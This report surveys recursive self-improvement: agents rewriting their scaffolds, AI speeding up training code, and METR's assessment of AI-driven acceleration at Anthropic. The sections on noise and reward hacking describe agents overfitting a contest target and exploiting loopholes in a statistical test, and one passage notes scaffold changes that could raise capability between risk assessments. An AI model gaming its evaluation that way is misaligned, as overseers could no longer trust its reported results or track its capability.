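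The researchers compared this method with giving GPT-5 the whole prompt and with an agent that summarised the text whenever its context window filled up. The table shows scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Task | Length in tokens | Whole prompt | Summaries | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a body of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 ($0.13) | 58 ($1.31) | 62 ($0.11) |
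| Combine facts from 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Label and count nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44 ($0.14) | 46 ($0.13) | 56 ($0.43) |
| Compare nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58 ($0.33) |

GPT-5's context window holds 272,000 tokens, so the last two prompts fit easily. The model failed at comparing pairs because the task needs a very large number of small steps, and a summary does not help with those. Letting the called models make their own calls, to a total depth of three, raised the score from 58 to 76.

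The comparison put summaries at some disadvantage, because a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote them to save money. Recursion was not always necessary. OpenCode, a coding agent given the text as a file, scored slightly better than the recursive method on the code questions (64) and the documents (94), but only 4.8 on comparing pairs. Keeping the text outside the context window may be enough for finding a few facts, while recursive calls help most when nearly every part of the text matters.

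The effect on time depends on whether the calls run in sequence or in parallel. A hundred ten-second calls take nearly 17 minutes in sequence, but could take about ten seconds in parallel if there are enough chips. Calls that depend on earlier answers must still run after them.

### Memory and weights that change with experience

Some of the hyperagents built themselves a stored memory to carry lessons from one task to the next. In one run, a hyperagent used this memory for a simple form of self-instrumentation. It recorded that a recent change had made it accept 94% of papers, that its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%, and that the next version needed clearer rules for rejection.

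Stored experience does not always help. In the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Phil Schmid describes PAST-Bench, a test of whether an agent's memory of earlier tasks improves its work on later ones. In many scenarios, turning memory on made no difference. A note is useful only if it is correct, applies to the new task and reaches the model at the right moment. Notes also take up space and time, so memory that does not improve accuracy slows the loop.

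An agent can instead store what it learns in its weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage again. When trained on the passage alone, it answered 33.5% of questions correctly. After it had learned through trial and error which notes worked best, training on both the passage and its notes raised this to 47%. Testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, and the model tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

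Changes to weights and scaffold can also support each other. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recordings of a larger model using the recursive scaffold. The small model's scores with that scaffold rose by a median of 28%, although the recordings came from unrelated tasks. People designed the training and the larger model supplied the examples, so the small model did not improve itself.

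### Do frozen weights set a ceiling?

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez et al., September 2026) argues that progress will probably stop eventually if the model never changes, but that we can infer little from this about what happens before then.

Their argument starts with simple arithmetic. Suppose quality starts at V₀ and can never exceed B, and round t adds a gain of ηₜ. Then

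η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An agent that starts at 60% and cannot exceed 90% can gain at most 30 points, so it could gain one point a round for no more than 30 rounds. Its gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

With a fixed scaffold, B is the best result the agent can reach with the tools it has. A new scaffold may raise B even though the weights stay the same. For example, an agent might write a script that runs one test in isolation, keep the script, and use it to check repairs that it could not check before.

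The argument therefore involves two ceilings, one for the current scaffold and a higher one for the best scaffold the model could ever build. Freezing the model's weights holds only the higher ceiling in place, so an agent far below it could improve at an increasing rate for a while. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues explicitly assume that rewriting the scaffold can widen what an agent can reach and that each model has some final limit. The second assumption would fail if the agent could call a stronger model or train a new one.

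If a system runs several copies of an agent and only picks the best answer, ten copies may find a good answer sooner than one, but the result can be no better than the best copy could have reached alone.

AI companies mostly schedule new risk assessments around events in training, such as a large increase in computing power. An agent that rewrites its scaffold between assessments could therefore become more capable without triggering a new assessment.

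The experiments on self-rewriting agents fit the first assumption but do not prove it. A frozen model's rise from 20% to 50% could mean that it can solve problems it couldn't before, or only that it solves problems more reliably. To distinguish these, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that gives one frozen model four scaffolds, ranging from no tools to the freedom to write and keep new ones. Researchers would record how many tasks the model can solve with each scaffold when it has many attempts. If better scaffolds never let the model solve new tasks, the first assumption is wrong.

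There is some evidence that task difficulty is another limit. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), one frozen model played text-based games, rewrote its scaffold and also rewrote the strategy for making those changes. Scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four moderately difficult games, but not at all on NetHack, which is much harder. The model may have been unable to play NetHack with any scaffold. It may also have scored too low for the system to tell good changes from bad ones. Zhou describes both problems.

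### Are the gains growing?

So far, the gains have mostly shrunk with successive rounds of changes. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave coding agents repeated chances to fix the same problems, the three rounds after the first attempt added 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 points for the stronger model. In one ELITE run, the first accepted change raised the score from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four added a total of 5 points.

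Some shrinkage in gains is inevitable with a percentage score, because it cannot go above 100%. Odds have no such limit, but the gains in that ELITE run shrank in much the same way when measured in odds. The first change tripled the odds of solving a task, from 1.5 to about 4.5, while the next four together multiplied them by about 1.5.

ELITE's results with a stronger model and an established scaffold are less clear. With Claude Opus 5.5, the score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted change, 80% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. The larger gains came later, but each of the 60 tasks is worth 1.7 points, so the first gain was only one extra task.

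Shrinking gains also occur without AI. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that in 401 sessions where programmers worked with AI, the amount of code changed tended to fall from one saved version to the next. They found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. People also make the big changes first and then polish, so this pattern does not show that an agent has reached its limit.

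Gains may also come simply from the system having had more attempts. Zhou cites work in which evolving a scaffold sometimes did no better than giving the original agent the extra compute, and the evolved scaffolds often fitted their practice tasks too closely. A fair test should therefore give both methods the same compute and score them on new tasks.

### Who sets the score?

People chose the tests in all of these experiments and supplied ELITE's fixed checks. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study improvement measured against a fixed external standard. Hyperagents can rewrite their improvement procedure, but in the main experiments they could not change how the system scored them or chose parents.

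This separation protects against reward hacking, but it also limits how far the loop can close. Schmid argues that full recursion would require a system to make its own tests harder without being able to cheat on them. Ren, Rong and colleagues mention one system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that changes its evaluation criteria as it searches. Otherwise, once the agents have mastered a test, the loop has to wait until people supply a new one.

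ELITE's results show why the choice of test matters even without cheating. In one variant, the researchers tested all seven children on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in each round and kept the best. The variant scored 91.7% on Pro, above the standard method's 85.6%. But it scored 62% on Polyglot, below both the standard method's 69.3% and the starting agent's 64%.

### Did the cycle get shorter?

ELITE produced the clearest fall in cycle time, but people designed it. The agents did not discover that they could skip the tests. The experiment therefore shows that better design could remove a large delay from the outer loop, not that the loop was speeding itself up.

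An agent's changes to itself may even make each cycle longer. The DGM's agents learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, which takes more computing than a single attempt. The DGM also tested its most promising agents on up to 200 tasks instead of 60. A better agent could therefore take longer to test, even if it needed fewer rounds to reach a given score.

Automating the outer loop can still save a lot of human time. Schmid reports that developers of the coding agent Cline improved its scaffold by hand, raising its score on a set of command-line tasks from 47% to 57%. A few months later, an agent applied the same method to Cline with a different model. It took 17 hours and about $50 of computing to raise the number of tasks solved from 69 to 79 out of 89.

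Researchers could test whether such a loop speeds itself up by freezing an early and a late version of the improver and giving both the same starting agent, model and hardware. They would then measure how long each takes to reach the same score on new tasks. The Hyperagents transfer test comes close to this, but it measured rounds rather than hours.

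## Experiments on AI systems that speed up AI training

Faster training would shorten one of the slowest parts of the outer loop, because new weights require a training run. Researchers test how much agents can speed up training by giving them the code that trains a small model, some chips and an automatic score.

### Anthropic's repeated speed test

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks that model to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and every version has to pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast.

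In June 2026 Anthropic reported a flaw in the test. Training time depends partly on the processor, and the company had run the test on whichever of several types was available. It repeated the test on a single type, with about 30 attempts per model.

| Model | Published speed-up | Speed-up on one fixed processor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
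| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 32.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 69.6 |

Anthropic has given both 42 and 52 as the original figure for Mythos Preview, but either is far higher than Claude Opus 4's. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, because it usually judged its result good enough after one further round of changes and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's, so it had the skill but did not always use it.

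Anthropic explains that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A person could make this code four times as fast within a working day, so it must start out very inefficient. Engineers at a leading AI company will usually have removed that kind of waste from the code that trains their largest models, so these figures do not mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster.

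In another of Anthropic's tests, a large speedup can represent little work. The task is to make a kernel run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a person would need one hour to make it 4 times as fast, eight hours for 200 times and 40 hours for 300 times. Claude Mythos 5 made it 431 times as fast in its best attempt. That is more than Anthropic expects from a person in a working week, but it does not make the model hundreds of times as productive as an engineer.

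### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has improved code that the company uses in its own work. An engineer supplies a working program and a second program that scores it automatically. AlphaEvolve has a Gemini model rewrite part of the working program, then runs and scores the new version. The best versions become starting points for further rewrites. The process resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that AlphaEvolve rewrites other programs rather than its own code.

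Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, cite two results from AlphaEvolve: a 23% speedup of an important kernel used to train Gemini, and a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

The faster kernel is a rare case of a model speeding up the training of its own successors, but the feedback is weak. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, as expected from Amdahl's law if the kernel takes up about 5% of that time. The scheduling rule lets Google run more jobs, as a slightly larger stock of chips would, but each job takes as long as before.

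AlphaEvolve can also find methods that people have missed. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how it found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

### Autoresearch, in sequence and in parallel

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published a simpler system called autoresearch. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that its AI agent worked on 630 lines of code that train a small language model. The agent changed the code, trained the model for about five minutes on one chip, and kept the change if the model's predictions improved. In about two days it ran some 700 trials and found about 20 improvements. Together, these cut the training time of a larger but still small model by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

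Karpathy said the improvements were real and he had missed them when tuning the code by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Most of them adjusted existing settings. Some critics compared autoresearch to AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for better model designs. Those methods mostly rely on random or evolutionary variation, whereas a language model can read papers, form a hypothesis and write arbitrary code.

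At five minutes each, 700 trials take more than two days, so the agent must have spent nearly all its time waiting for results. A model that thought ten times faster would have finished only slightly sooner. Adding chips helped much more. When engineers let the agent run trials in parallel, it completed about 910 in eight hours, compared with 96 when it ran them one at a time.

Each trial still took about five minutes, but a new result arrived every 32 seconds on average. At that rate, the first 96 results would have taken about 50 minutes instead of eight hours. If one turn of the outer loop consists of testing a hundred separate ideas, extra hardware shortens that turn almost tenfold, but it saves less time when ideas build on one another.

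An agent can also save time by running fewer trials. Only about 3% of autoresearch's trials led to a lasting improvement. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a model that ranks proposed changes before the agent runs any of them. The model tries to identify the most promising proposals rather than predict each score. With this ranking, agents got better results from the same budget and reached them sooner. If such a model could screen out half of autoresearch's failures without losing any successes, the search would take about half as long.

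Agents can also cause delays. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let two coding agents run about 10,000 training trials over two weeks. In its first session, Claude Code lost about 22 hours by stopping several times to ask for directions, despite instructions to continue. OpenAI's Codex almost never stopped but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings. The staff intervened about 100 times in all, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

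### Agents that choose their own experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which agents also proposed the hypotheses. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. This stands in for the problem people may face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score depends on two reference points. The floor is how well the weak model does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

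(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an Anthropic experiment, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores in roughly a week. A group of AI agents that shared their findings recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the humans' method would score 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%.

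Two people work about 80 hours in a week, so the agents' 800 hours were ten times as many. The difference in cost was smaller. At $150 an hour, 80 hours of research costs $12,000. Agents can also work in parallel and through the night. Ten of them would finish 800 hours of work in less than three and a half days, so a company that cares most about speed might prefer the agents even at a higher price.

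The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those in Anthropic's products. This limits how much time the experiment saved, because researchers still have to find out which ideas work at full scale, where each test is slower and more expensive. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and few open problems in AI safety have such clear lower and upper limits for scoring results.

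### The expenditure horizon

Agents achieve much less when people have already optimised the code. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) gave agents the code for the 78th record, which took about 86 seconds to run, and measured how much further they could reduce that time.

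METR summarises the results as an expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The budget includes the cost of experiments, which a time horizon leaves out. METR estimated human performance partly from interviews with two leading contributors, who needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

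Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster. Its horizon of $3,300 corresponds to 22 hours of human work. METR estimates that people had put about 1,650 hours into the contest.

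The dollar figures are uncertain because nobody recorded how long contributors worked. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better scaffold could make them much cheaper but would not greatly increase the total speed-up. The two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. The agents, by contrast, ran many trials on fairly ordinary ideas. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings.

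### Noise and reward hacking

Trying hundreds of variants makes it easy to mistake luck for progress. Training times and scores vary slightly from run to run, even when the code is the same. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.2% and an agent tests 700 changes that have no effect, the luckiest one will probably look about 0.6% better than the original. In METR's test, all the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise of this kind, and it disappeared when METR reran their programs.

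Some of the other gains were real but came from changes that worked only because they fitted the contest's exact target, and would not have helped anyone train another model. METR regards this as a form of reward hacking. The contest's maintainer reviewed the main changes and would have accepted those responsible for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those changes, Opus 4.8's improvement falls from 1.5% to about 0.9%.

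Agents in Prime Intellect's earlier experiments had also exploited loopholes in the statistical test for a new record. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company's larger experiment with 18 models, set fixed conditions for each claim and used a checking program that no agent could change. A monitoring model found no cheating in hundreds of hourly reports.

Confirming a single record is slow because an agent must train the model eight times. Agents recovered some of this time by studying the noise in their results. The company had given them an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs they measured it themselves. In 42 runs they also found that results varied much less when two trials started from the same random numbers, which let them detect smaller differences between methods without extra trials. Most of the runs in which agents measured the noise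 were among the most successful.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples to explain why an agent's gains come quickly at first and slowly later. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach the whole tree. The apples are possible improvements, and the low ones are whichever ones the agent can find.

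The share of apples left on the tree is

λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term describes the low apples, which both can pick, and the second describes the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000 spent.

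| Budget | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

The agent's expenditure horizon here is about $5,000. Running it for twice as long adds almost nothing, because it has already picked nearly every apple it can reach. The best way to spend $10,000 is to give about $1,800 to the agent and the rest to people, who together pick 71% of the apples.

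Most economic models of self-improvement, including those of Eth and Davidson, represent the state of research with a single number, so better AI makes progress permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, each new agent brings a jump in progress, and then the pace returns to the human one. If companies release new agents often enough, the jumps could look like a smooth rise.

### How well the model fits

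Several groups have tested Claude Opus 4.8 on training code, and its results depended heavily on the starting point.

| Test | Starting code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speed test | A person could make it 4 times as fast in 4 to 8 hours | 33 times as fast |
| Prime Intellect's 18-model test | A tuned baseline, well short of the human record | 8% fewer training steps |
| METR's NanoGPT test | A person needs about 16 hours for each 1% | 1.5% faster |

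The tests used different measures and budgets, but their results fit the model's prediction that an agent finds less to improve where people have already made improvements. This is weak support, because any theory in which good ideas run out would predict the same.

A more distinctive prediction is that agents' progress slows faster than people's. METR's evidence on people fits this well, since contributors needed about the same effort for each 1% improvement when training took three minutes as when it took one and a half. Prime Intellect's test provides longer runs for agents, which had to reduce the number of training steps from a starting point of 3,290 without internet access. The best human result was 2,600 steps.

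| Model | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day afterwards | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 75 | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 81 | 3.0 days |

All five slowed down. The table somewhat exaggerates the change because the company usually ran several attempts for a day and continued only the best.

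The results fit less well with a fixed ceiling. Claude Fable 5 saved slightly more steps after the first day than during it, and finished at 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. It did this partly by retesting ideas that had failed. Some changes that were useless at first helped once the rest of the method had changed, and some pairs of changes helped together although each did harm alone. One late retest saved another 31 steps. The apple-picking model assumes that the difficulty of each improvement is fixed, but here some improvements made others easier to achieve.

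In Prime Intellect's May 2026 experiment, both agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps, with Claude Code reaching 2,930, but they relied heavily on methods that other contributors had recently published. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. None of the runs in the 18-model test produced a fundamentally new method either, but AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result shows that automated search can sometimes beat a result that people have studied for decades.

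Newer models also save many more steps. In the 18-model test, GPT-5.5 saved 56 steps in a day and Claude Fable 5 saved 280. The two models came out within months of each other, and the test did not include later models such as GPT-6 Astra. If the savings keep growing this quickly, the most that each agent can save may matter less than how soon a better agent replaces it.

### When the gains would feed on themselves

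Cunningham and Shetty extend their model to agents that improve AI itself. The apples one generation picks make the next generation taller. Suppose 10 cm of extra height brings enough new apples within reach to make the next generation 12 cm taller. Each gain is then larger than the last as long as the apples remain equally dense. If 10 cm makes the next generation only 8 cm taller, the gains shrink each time and never total more than 50 cm.

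The number of improvements just beyond the agents' current abilities therefore matters more than the total number left to find. None of these experiments measured that number directly, because the agents worked on small models or single parts of a larger system, and no agent then used everything it had found to train a successor.

The answer probably differs between stages of AI development. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well on prompts and scaffolds, where trials take few resources, and less well on pretraining. METR expects that some improvements to post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks, will also take few resources to check. PostTrainBench, presented at an ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement (*Oral Session II*, 2026), tests whether agents can automate post-training.

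Pretraining is the hardest stage to speed up this way. Companies can test a new method on small models first, but METR notes that its effect on a leading model may be unclear until the company has spent millions of dollars on training.

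## Observations from inside AI companies

Experiments on small models cannot show whether many separate gains add up to faster progress on the largest models. Only the companies that train these largest models can observe this directly, though they occasionally give independent evaluators access.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified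 tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result.

Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results METR got using different methods.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
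|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. It allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* explains (Brinsa, 2026). The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, because passing the newest tests shows a large improvement only if they are much harder than the old ones. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models are also close to full marks on more and more of the tests, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

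METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide.

The estimated speedup also depends on the starting period, because Anthropic may have progressed more slowly than usual before late 2025. Suppose its long-run pace was 10 points a year, but its pace in the period METR used for comparison was only 8. A later pace of 15.2 points a year would then be 1.9 times the pace in that period but only about 1.5 times the long-run pace.

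Data from models that Anthropic never released make a lasting change in pace more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. Such a jump would be weak evidence about the loop, since later turns of the loop would bring no more than earlier ones did. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump a much poorer fit.

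METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. This means 80% of the increase in pace, which is much less than 80% of the progress. If Anthropic's old pace is 1 and its new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. This estimate is rough because the 80% describes October 2026, while the 1.9 covers a whole year, and METR thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

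The evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". METR therefore mostly observed people working faster with AI.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could speed up other AI developers. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected a finding, but not what Anthropic had removed.

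Readers can therefore assess the 1.9, but they have to take the 80% on trust. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The full version might not settle either point, since METR describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several interpretations.

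A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and kept control of its methods and conclusions. But it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. The evaluators worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

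Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. Brinsa reports that the public version of its August 2026 risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speed-up might plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

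The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. Cotra explains that the company meets it by seeing or expecting progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method can determine whether a company is found to have crossed such a threshold.

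### Code, staff surveys and tests of judgment

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In October, Infobae reported, citing the company's securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

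The older and newer figures may count code slightly differently, but a rise from 8 to 45 between one quarter and the next is hard to reconcile with any measure of research progress. METR estimates a doubling over the whole year. Agents can produce code so easily that its volume is now almost uninformative.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are useful, but they did not save four years of work, because Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to make them.

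In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, counting only projects they would have pursued anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

The company also tested Claude's judgment, because output matters less if people still have to make all the decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the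 time. For another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

These results suggest that if a share w of a researcher's decisions are poor, the model would make the better choice in a share 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) of all cases, which exceeds one half only when w is above 68%. Few researchers at Anthropic can be wrong that often, so handing over every decision to the model would probably have made research worse in early 2026. Asking the model for a second opinion could still help a lot, provided the researcher can tell when to follow it.

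Later figures suggest Claude's role has grown quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Like the tests of judgment, the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is compatible with METR's finding about the most important parts of training if Claude mostly leads the less important work.

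### OpenAI's figures

*Research acceleration* (2026), a September post by OpenAI, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. By November, the median was $2,400, according to a second OpenAI post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026).

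OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold. This is less dramatic than it sounds if the share began very low. It could have risen from 0.1% to 10%, for instance.

In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on serving software.

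With a success rate of 46% per task, most longer projects depend on people. If tasks succeed or fail independently, an agent would complete a project of four such tasks unaided about 4% of the time. At 79% per task it would do so 39% of the time, and at 25% almost never. This fits OpenAI's finding that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The resulting delay depends on how soon somebody notices that the agent is stuck.

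Agents have already reduced the time OpenAI researchers spend waiting for help from colleagues. Researchers used to take technical problems to a shared message channel or to other teams' office hours. Traffic in the channel and attendance at office hours have fallen, and one team has stopped holding office hours. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly as well.

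### Can people tell how much faster they are?

The fourfold uplift in Anthropic's survey is only as reliable as people's sense of their own speed. METR tested that sense in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

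A task that would have taken 100 minutes therefore took 119, while the programmer felt that it had taken 80. This means the programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the respondents to Anthropic's survey made the same error, their reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no reason to expect the same error from different people using far better tools a year later, so this only shows that people can greatly overestimate a gain that is still large.

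The trial has become hard to repeat. In follow-up work in early 2026, between 30% and 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it will appear to have no effect in a trial that leaves out those five. The newer results therefore probably understate the benefit, and they miss many of the heaviest users.

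Surveys can also make AI seem further from automating research than it is. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, poor framing and overly coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

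By October 2026, Anthropic staff who voted in informal emoji-reaction polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that the figure is less far-fetched than it sounds, because doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the labour.

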